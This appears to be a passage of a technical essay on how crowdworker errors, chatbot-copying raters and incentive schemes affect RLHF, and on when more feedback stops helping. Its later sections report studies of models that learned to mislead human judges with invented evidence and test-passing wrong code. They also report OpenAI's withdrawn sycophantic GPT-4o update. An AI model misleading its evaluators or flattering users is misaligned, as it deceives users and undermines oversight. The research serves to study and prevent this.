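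More recent figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in the United States in mid-2025 for surveys about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged four of 50 people (8%) on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so a high rating did not rule out this behavior.

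If those shares of a rating pool copied one chatbot, the pool, however large it was, would be equivalent to at most about 156 independent raters in the first case and fewer than two in the second. A developer therefore can't use one figure for all crowdworkers. Estimates differ even for Prolific. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey there in which 34% of participants said they had used a language model on open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin also couldn't check who had actually used a language model.

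Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers rather than raters. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This doesn't show how many raters cheat, because many researchers could encounter the problem even if few raters cause it, and some may have missed AI-generated text. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

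People who use a chatbot to write their answers may still do comparisons themselves, because a comparison takes only a click. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. Only 67% of the suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots that the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Nearly all of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect the platform. In a comparison task, people who click without reading would choose at random, so a developer would need more data, but this would not create a floor on error.

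Contractors on Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, have to justify their choices, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. A contractor might choose honestly and have a chatbot write the justification, so a rating may reflect a real preference even if its justification reads like ChatGPT.

Carelessness can be just as common. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and AI models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several. In an annotation task for the paper, researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers because of inattention or poor work, though some of the 23 may have been honest people who were bad at the task. The researchers still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students had cost $68.75 per 100.

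### Pay, deadlines and boredom

Alice blames the contracts, and told New Scientist that companies offer starvation wages to people who are struggling and drop them when a project ends without warning. Other reporting supports parts of this. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports Outlier rates below the legal minimum wage in several countries, including $7 for a worker in Germany. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the workforce, so people had to compete for work.

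Short projects also weaken the threat of dismissal. Suppose a contractor paid by the task earns $500 a week honestly and $1,000 with a chatbot, and each week of cheating carries a 10% chance of losing the job. A week of cheating gains the contractor $500. If the project has four more weeks to run, it also puts $2,000 of honest earnings at risk, an expected loss of only $200. If the job would last another 100 weeks, the expected loss is $5,000, far more than the gain.

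Depending on the income can discourage raters from cheating or push them into it. La Nación reports on a study of 35 European contractors at Outlier, who earned an average of €1,214 a month. Many got 70% to 100% of their income from the platform, so they had a lot to lose if they were caught cheating. But Carol started using AI because she was afraid that mistakes would lose her the job, and a stricter penalty for errors might have made her start sooner.

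Higher pay wouldn't necessarily stop dishonest rating. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that some contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI earn over $50 an hour, and that one of them called the work "very rote", with guidelines that kept changing and contradicted themselves. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter said they "felt no joy in the work". None of this reporting compares how often well-paid and badly paid raters cheat. A developer could find out by randomly assigning pay rates and time limits and comparing the quality of the answers.

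### Checks on raters

The standard defence is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. With 20 such items and a pass mark of 15, a rater who is right 90% of the time passes 99% of the time, and a random clicker passes 2% of the time. Someone who always picks the worse answer fails almost every item. But a rater who copies a chatbot passes as easily as an honest one if the chatbot is right 90% of the time. A rater who answers factual questions honestly and misreports only on questions of value also passes as easily, because the developer has no answer key for questions of value.

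Unusual questions sometimes reveal who is using a chatbot. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. A question like this stops working once raters know about it, and raters who only compare responses don't write an answer that could be checked this way.

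Timing checks catch people who click through too fast to have read anything, but they seem less useful against raters who use chatbots. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the suspected AI users were faster. Yet of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-generated answers, 28 listed unusually fast completion as a sign, and reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for it too. Requiring a minimum time also penalizes skilled raters who work quickly, and a cheat can wait before submitting.

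Platforms can watch raters more closely. Bob's employer used a tool that took screenshots at random moments, and Bob could see ChatGPT open in another tab or desktop folders whose names revealed its use. Screenshots miss anyone who uses a chatbot on a phone, and they collect a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Blocking copy and paste also has problems. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, and 14% lacked the usual keystroke record, perhaps because participants had disabled the survey's code.

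A simple way to discourage raters from using AI is to ask them politely not to. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with four of 50 who weren't asked, though a difference that small could be chance. Preventing AI use can also make the work worse. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked people not to use language models, the summaries those people wrote contained fewer of the keywords carrying essential information.

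Many companies also have contractors review each other's work. An internal document that Cox obtained tells OpenAI's reviewers not to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also forbids reviewers to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, since that would help the contractors hide it. Xu and Malkin had two people judge the survey responses by eye, and 11 participants whom the other checks had flagged passed as human.

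Reviewers will also accuse honest raters. Suppose that 10% of raters use AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the honest raters. They flag 8% of the pool correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so more than a third of the accused are honest. Reviewers also have no writing style to recognize when a rater submits only a choice between A and B.

### Paying for informative agreement

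Another approach is to make honest work pay better than cheating, even on items where nobody knows the right answer. Simply paying raters for agreeing with each other fails, because everyone can earn the full amount by always clicking the left-hand answer. Economists and computer scientists have designed better rules, known as peer prediction. In a version that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, a rater earns money for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and loses money for agreeing with them on different items, where a match can only reflect a habit such as clicking left.

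Suppose that each right answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, that the colleague is honest and right 80% of the time, and that the two make mistakes independently. The rule pays $1 for a match on the shared item and deducts $1 if the rater's answer to a second item matches the colleague's answer to a third. An honest rater who is also right 80% of the time matches the colleague on the shared item 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and on unrelated items half the time, so they earn 18 cents on average. The other strategies work out as follows:

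| What the rater does | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 cents |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always clicks left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the worse answer on purpose | 32% | 50% | −18 cents |
| Copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 74% | 50% | 24 cents |

The rule defeats laziness and sabotage but makes copying a chatbot's answers more profitable than honest work. A rater and a colleague who copy the same chatbot always match on the shared item and earn 50 cents each.

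*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to raters who copy a chatbot's answers. The developer first collects the chatbot's own answers, then scores raters only on agreement that those answers don't explain. In the example, the developer could sort the items by the chatbot's choice and apply the same payment rule within each group. A copier gives the same answer to every item in a group, so they match another rater as often on different items as on shared ones, and they earn nothing. Two honest raters match 68% of the time on a shared item but only about 61.5% of the time on different items from the same group, so they earn about 6.5 cents each.

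The payment for honest work shrinks as the chatbot improves. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, honest raters earn less than one cent, because their agreement adds little to what the chatbot already supplies. The developer must also know which chatbot people are using. The researchers report that their method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets, and prove that it works under certain conditions.

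A more serious problem with peer prediction is that it can penalize correct answers when most honest raters make the same mistake. In the warfarin case, 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer. A pharmacologist who picks the right one matches a random colleague 40% of the time, while a typical rater matches 52% of the time. The pharmacologist therefore earns 12 cents less on average, which gives them a reason to choose the answer they expect most raters to prefer.

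The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, can avoid this. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will choose each one. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, and raters also earn a reward for accurate predictions. If 40% of raters pick the right warfarin answer and the average prediction was 25%, those who picked it earn ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while the majority earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The expert minority does better because it knew most people would get the question wrong.

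This works only if enough people know the answer and expect to be outnumbered. If raters had predicted that 45% would choose the right answer, the rule would not have picked it. The rule also assumes a large pool of raters who mostly answer honestly and draw similar conclusions about others from their own opinion. And a rater can ask a chatbot for both the answer and the prediction.

### Raters who want to steer the model

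Payments may not deter people who care more about the model than about the money. Raters can gain from misreporting even under the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, as in the earlier example where fans of the blunt answer pretended to prefer the vague one to the gentle one. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method could remove this incentive without payments. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

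Suppose that five raters want a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and that the developer uses the average, which is 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the average to 8 by reporting 23. If the developer uses the median instead, this exaggeration has no effect, because the middle value is still 5. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the chatbot less blunt.

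Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for learning from diverse raters have the same weakness as averaging. In the worst case, under one such method, a single strategic rater can deprive the group of almost all the benefit the best model would have given it. In their contrived example, one rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about. One rater in a thousand has much less influence in an ordinary dataset that pools everyone's votes.

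Guaranteeing that no rater can gain by lying can make the model much worse. With k raters, any such "strategyproof" method can produce a model that gives the raters only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. For 100 raters, that is a hundredth, and unlimited data doesn't help. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about voting. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always pick the same voter's favorite or always choose between the same two options. That voter's favorite may be terrible for everyone else, and both of the two options may be nearly worthless.

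Their compromise extends the median to many features at once:

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each rater from that rater's own comparisons, along with its margin of error.
2. For each feature, such as bluntness or length, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Raters can still gain slightly by misreporting, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. If raters answer honestly, the model's shortfall is at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, leaving out constants and a factor for how well each rater's comparisons cover the relevant answers. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer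 who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

The guarantee also requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Such separate adjustments may not be possible in real models, since more detailed answers are usually longer. The method is most plausible for a small panel whose members each answer many questions about a few well-defined values. It would do nothing about a panel member who lets a chatbot answer, because those answers would count toward the median as if they were the member's sincere preference.

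## Whether training dilutes or amplifies raters' errors

Raters' errors affect users only through the model that developers train on the ratings. That model may make the errors less often than the raters did, or far more often, depending largely on whether an error got the most votes from raters.

### From a 60/40 vote to near certainty

Suppose that raters prefer flattering answers to frank ones by 60/40, so the Bradley-Terry model gives flattery a reward 0.41 higher. Before training, the AI model flatters a fraction f₀ of the time. Training changes this to f, and aims for the highest value of

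0.41 × f − k × [f ln(f/f₀) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − f₀))]

The first term is the average reward from flattery. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and k sets the strength of the penalty for moving. At the maximum, the log-odds of flattery have risen by 0.41/k. In general, training multiplies the weight of every output by exp(reward/k), and so multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp(reward gap/k).

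With k = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that flattered 10% of the time had odds of 1 to 9. These become 6.4 to 1, so it now flatters about 87% of the time. Other values of k give:

| k | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

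A developer could limit this by raising k, but that would also weaken everything useful the model learns from the raters.

The same effect also strengthens correct majorities. In the earlier example, 60% of raters are right on ordinary items and 40% on biased ones, which make up a fifth of the total. If a model starts out choosing at random between the two answers, training with k = 0.1 makes it right 98% of the time on ordinary items and 2% on biased ones, or 79% overall. A majority vote of 101 raters gave almost the same figures. Much like a vote among many raters, training therefore suppresses errors that only a minority makes, but leads the model to repeat a majority's errors almost every time.

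The formula describes training that reaches its exact optimum, which real training only approximates. It also takes the rewards as given, though the reward model may have learned them badly.

### What more comparisons can fix

A reward model can be wrong even when its raters are right, because it learns from a limited sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this problem by using one large reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized an AI model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

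One of their methods was best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They found that the true score approximately followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). Halving b would therefore double the best achievable gain. More comparisons generally gave higher true scores and less over-optimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

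This supports collecting more feedback, but the experiment had no shared rater error, because the large reward model's choices defined the truth.

### Sycophancy with unlimited feedback

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, remove the sampling problem by assuming that the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each alternative. They also assume that the developer can give any answer any score and trains the model to the exact optimum. Any increase in sycophancy under these conditions comes from the raters' preferences, so more feedback of the same kind can't prevent it.

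They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and answers that either agree with it or correct it. Agreement grows if and only if

average of exp(reward/k) for agreeing answers > average of exp(reward/k) for correcting answers

where both averages are over the answers the starting model would give. When k is large, this is nearly the same as comparing the average rewards. As k falls, the answers with the highest rewards dominate the averages, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, it agrees 58% of the time after training with k = 1, but only 26% with k = 0.5. Heavier training finds the few excellent corrections.

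The change also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model hardly changes if it is confident of the facts and so almost never agrees with a false belief. But this protection weakens as k gets smaller. If a model flatters once in 10,000 answers and the votes are 60/40, training with k = 0.1 raises the rate only to about 0.6%, but k = 0.05 raises it to 25%.

The rewards come from raters' votes, here between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average log odds of these votes favour agreement. Agreement can win most of the votes and still have the lower average reward, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% in the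 rest. It wins 54% of all votes, but the average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because the raters hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models would be less sycophantic if other people rated the answers, but they don't test this.

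Their experiments tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user. In each prompt, a user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's reply with "Are you sure?" An AI model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones for each prompt, and three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

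They then tried best-of-N selection on answers from a different AI model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

These figures also mean the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so optimization should usually make answers more truthful. The 30% to 40% may be too high or too low, because the AI model had different instructions for the two sets of answers and may have written them in different styles. The researchers didn't control for length or positive tone. Since these reward models learned from limited data, the experiments can't show how much of the preference for agreement came from raters.

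To prevent the increase, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = k × ln(average exp(reward/k) for agreeing answers / average exp(reward/k) for correcting answers)

If this is negative, there is no penalty. In the opening example, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the reward for flattery and leaves the model flattering 10% of the time. They prove that this correction gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. They haven't tested the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

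The penalty requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect when an answer agrees with them, and the votes don't contain this information. Detection is hard because an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. An AI model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to agree with false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

Gaikwad derives a similar condition under which optimization gives more weight to prompts where raters are biased. But in the derivation, optimization changes how often each prompt occurs, whereas ordinary RLHF changes only the answers. The condition would apply if the developer selected prompts by their scores.

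### Training that makes raters worse

In the cases so far, training changed how often the model repeats raters' errors, while the raters' error rate stayed fixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can raise the error rate too. They used RLHF to train models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct.

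The 35 people who judged the story questions had the story in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The judges also made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
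|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, judges were right 57% of the time before training and 41.5% after. If judges were equally likely to be right on every question and erred independently, a majority of 101 judges would have been right about 92% of the time before training and 4% after. A developer who relied on these judges' measured accuracy on the old model's answers would have greatly overestimated their accuracy on the new model's.

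Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read but could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. People used the full three minutes on the story questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the results. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

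Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training program cut each story from about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The AI model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

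They repeated the story experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes with a newer AI model that reasoned before answering. When both the AI model and the reward model had the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it answered. They didn't repeat the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment.

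The training program also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but in their post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the post, the original researchers write that many companies with less computing power than the largest developers also have to shorten their inputs. The researchers left the story out of the reward model's input because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

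That reply is reasonable for some kinds of feedback, such as quick ratings of answers about long legal documents, and the human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But a reward model that can't see the evidence can reward only how an answer sounds, which is much worse than the 60/40 bias in the earlier example. The story experiments therefore show what happens when feedback contains almost no information about correctness, and are little evidence about RLHF in which raters can check most answers.

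### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. After the update was released on 25 April 2025, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

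The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this and other changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in how much users' ratings count can determine whether training reduces or amplifies flattery. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for frank answers and users' ratings are 0.41 higher for flattering ones. If the ratings count half as much as the primary reward, frank answers score about 0.1 higher overall, and training with k = 0.1 reduces flattery from 10% to 4%. If the two count equally, flattering answers score about 0.1 higher, and the same training raises flattery from 10% to 24%.

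OpenAI was not short of feedback. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so if one in a thousand left a single rating, OpenAI would receive half a million ratings a week. Users were also rating answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. The case fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with independent raters. Chandna and colleagues accept the case as a real example of the incentive to mislead, but stress that user ratings differ from the paid comparisons in standard RLHF.

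More user feedback before the release made things worse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials could not have exposed a bias that the users shared.

### Models that outperform their supervisors

A trained model can also make fewer errors than the people or systems that labelled its data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong AI models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed the weaker ones. When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. A training method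 that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers closed much more of the gap.

The result was much weaker on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. There the stronger models usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends partly on the kind of error in the labels. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of items correctly and makes its mistakes at random. A student that always gives the right answer agrees with 80% of the labels, and no rule that carries over to new items can do better, so training pushes the student towards right answers. Now suppose the supervisor is wrong on exactly those items where the worse answer sounds more confident. A student that learns "choose the accurate answer, unless the other one sounds more confident" agrees with every label, so training pushes the student towards that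 rule. The student may still do better than its supervisor if it first learns the simpler rule, to choose the accurate answer, and training stops before it learns the exception.

Most sets of labels would contain both random and shared errors. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of items, and three-quarters of those mistakes are random, a student that learns everything predictable about the labels is right 95% of the time. It closes three-quarters of the gap between its supervisor and perfect accuracy but repeats all of the supervisor's shared errors. A model that outperforms its raters on average may therefore still have all of their biases. The forum-vote experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since more data reduced the reward model's preference for length only towards the level in the votes.

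Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training with other models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisor's. This makes sense because a student can correct a label only if it has information that the supervisor lacks. A large model has learned more pharmacology than most raters, so it might learn from their easier comparisons to favor accuracy and apply this to warfarin. But it may be no better informed than they are about a popular misconception that is common in its training text. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easy for future models to imitate, which would make a rule like "choose what the rater would choose" easier to learn.

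Comparisons may also be a poor way to get this benefit. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) found that fine-tuning on unreliable example answers still improved a model, but then training it with DPO on unreliable comparisons did not improve it further. They got better results by using the comparisons to replace bad example answers and then fine-tuning the model again.

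## How to decide when more feedback stops helping

At some point, a developer would gain more by improving its raters or its questions than by buying another batch of the same feedback. A team can estimate when it has reached that point as follows:

1. Build a set of reference items whose answers don't come from the rater pool.
2. Have raters judge these items, some of them twice, and estimate how accurate the raters are, how often they make the same mistakes, and how many of their answers are careless.
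3. Divide the budget between new items and extra raters per item.
4. Train reward models on growing subsets of the comparisons, test each one on the reference items, and fit a curve to the results.
5. Compare the gain from the next batch of comparisons with the gain from spending the same money on lowering the error floor. Stop buying comparisons when lowering the floor is cheaper.

### Building reference items

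The team's method for establishing the right answer depends on the item. For code, it can run the program. For the warfarin question, it can look up the interaction or ask a pharmacologist who hasn't seen the votes. It can also plant an error in a correct answer, so it knows which version is worse without asking anyone.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict way of checking comparisons. Annotators saw the conversation, the two answers and AI-written notes on what the user wanted and how to judge that pair. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. This should prevent many careless mistakes, but such annotators can still share a bias with ordinary raters, and an AI assistant can share a misconception with the model that wrote the answers.

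Mistakes in the reference answers distort the raters' measured error rate. If raters are wrong on 20% of items, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong for unrelated reasons, the raters will seem to be wrong on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23% of items. If the 5% are wrong because the experts share the raters' misconceptions, the raters will seem to be wrong on only 15%. The second case is more dangerous because the team will think its raters are more accurate than they are.

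The team should therefore have at least two experts answer each item separately before relying on it. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, human raters' labels for the outcomes of scientific questions agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.17). The researchers concluded that they couldn't validate any judge, human or AI, against such labels. They recommend using fewer labels, defining each by conditions a rater can check, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any judge.

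About 1,700 reference items are enough to measure an error rate of 22% with a standard error of one percentage point. The items should resemble the prompts that users send and the answers that the current model writes. If the team adds extra misleading items to study them more closely, it has to give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

### Measuring the pool

The team next mixes reference items into the raters' ordinary work and records who gave each answer and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets available to researchers don't always have reliable rater identities. Without reliable identities, nobody can compare a rater's two answers to the same item or check whether the same raters keep making mistakes on the same items.

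The team should calculate each rater's accuracy, the share of reference items they get right, separately for each type of question. Measuring how often most of the pool is wrong takes many more ratings. In the earlier voting example, a fifth of the items misled most raters, but the majority in a sample of 25 raters would be wrong on about 29% of items. This is because the pool's majorities are so narrow that a sample of that size reverses around 15% of them by chance. With 101 raters per item, the sample majority would be wrong on 21% of items, close to the true 20%. Few teams could afford this for every item, but for 300 items it takes about 30,000 judgements.

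For numerical scores, the team subtracts the reference score from each rating. The average difference is the shared bias b. The correlation between different raters' deviations on the same answer is c, which determines the effective number of raters.

Retests help estimate how many ratings are careless. The team picks pairs in which one answer is obviously better and shows them to the same people in a later session with the positions swapped. Attentive raters should nearly always choose the same answer both times. Someone who clicks at random will do so half the time, and someone who always clicks left never will. If 90% of choices stay the same, between 10% and 20% of raters are careless, depending on which habit is more common. Raters who copy a chatbot will usually pass, so retests don't measure dishonesty in general.

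A team shouldn't delete every inconsistent answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who had no preference, but improving the task if the answers depend on its wording. They also cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. A "can't tell" button would show the team which comparisons to send to someone better informed.

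### More items or more raters per item

A team with a budget of 10,000 judgements could have one rater judge each of 10,000 pairs or five raters judge each of 2,000. If raters are right 60% of the time and err independently, one vote carries (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 units of information, by the earlier formula for random error. A majority vote of five raters is right 68% of the time and carries 0.13 units, while five votes on separate pairs carry 0.20 in total. So one rater per pair is better if new pairs cost nothing to create.

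Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied the case where new items cost money. They took 12 datasets with known labels, simulated buying labels that each had a fixed chance of being wrong, trained decision trees on the results and tested them against the true labels. When a new item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

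The formula gives the same result. An item with one label costs four units of money and provides 0.04 units of information, or 0.010 per unit of money. An item with five labels costs eight units of money and provides 0.13 units of information, or about 0.017 per unit of money. At this level of accuracy, five labels per item are better than one whenever a new item costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label.

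Relabelling existing items sometimes worked better than adding new ones, even when new items were free. On a mushroom dataset with labels that were 60% accurate, Sheng and colleagues got better results by relabelling 100 existing items than by adding new ones. When they started with 50 items and labels were 80% accurate, adding new items worked better. They explain that relabelling helps most once the learning curve has flattened, because more examples of the same quality then add little.

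AI models can write new pairs of answers for almost nothing, so one rater per pair is a sensible default for training data. But if a specialist spends an hour writing each prompt, extra raters per pair are probably worth the money.

A team that buys extra labels can choose where to use them. In a further experiment, Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels and then added more. Spreading the extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Giving them to items where both the existing labels and a set of trained models left the correct label uncertain raised this to 79.5%. Choosing the items with the most evenly split labels worked badly in the long run, because most of the new labels went to a few items and none went to items whose first labels were unanimous but wrong.

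All of these results assume independent errors. Sheng and colleagues expect real labelers' errors to be correlated, and say future work should test this with real people. Uncertain items should therefore go to people outside the pool, at least on subjects where the pool did badly on the reference items.

Another way to save money is to choose more informative pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to label pairs that the reward model scored similarly, and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training. But the labels came from a simulated rater, and the researchers treated every pair as equally hard to judge. People may find pairs with similar scores the hardest to judge, so their errors on those pairs could be larger and more widely shared.

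### Test sets need more raters

The best division is different for a test set, which must reliably show which of two models is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to, using crowdworkers who rated images for $0.004 per rating. For most budgets, two raters per image gave the lowest error. When an AI model supplied an initial estimate, one rater was enough.

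Other researchers recommend many more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests based on several real datasets with multiple ratings per item. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, though this nearly always took more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even 100 ratings per item could be better than more items with fewer ratings each.

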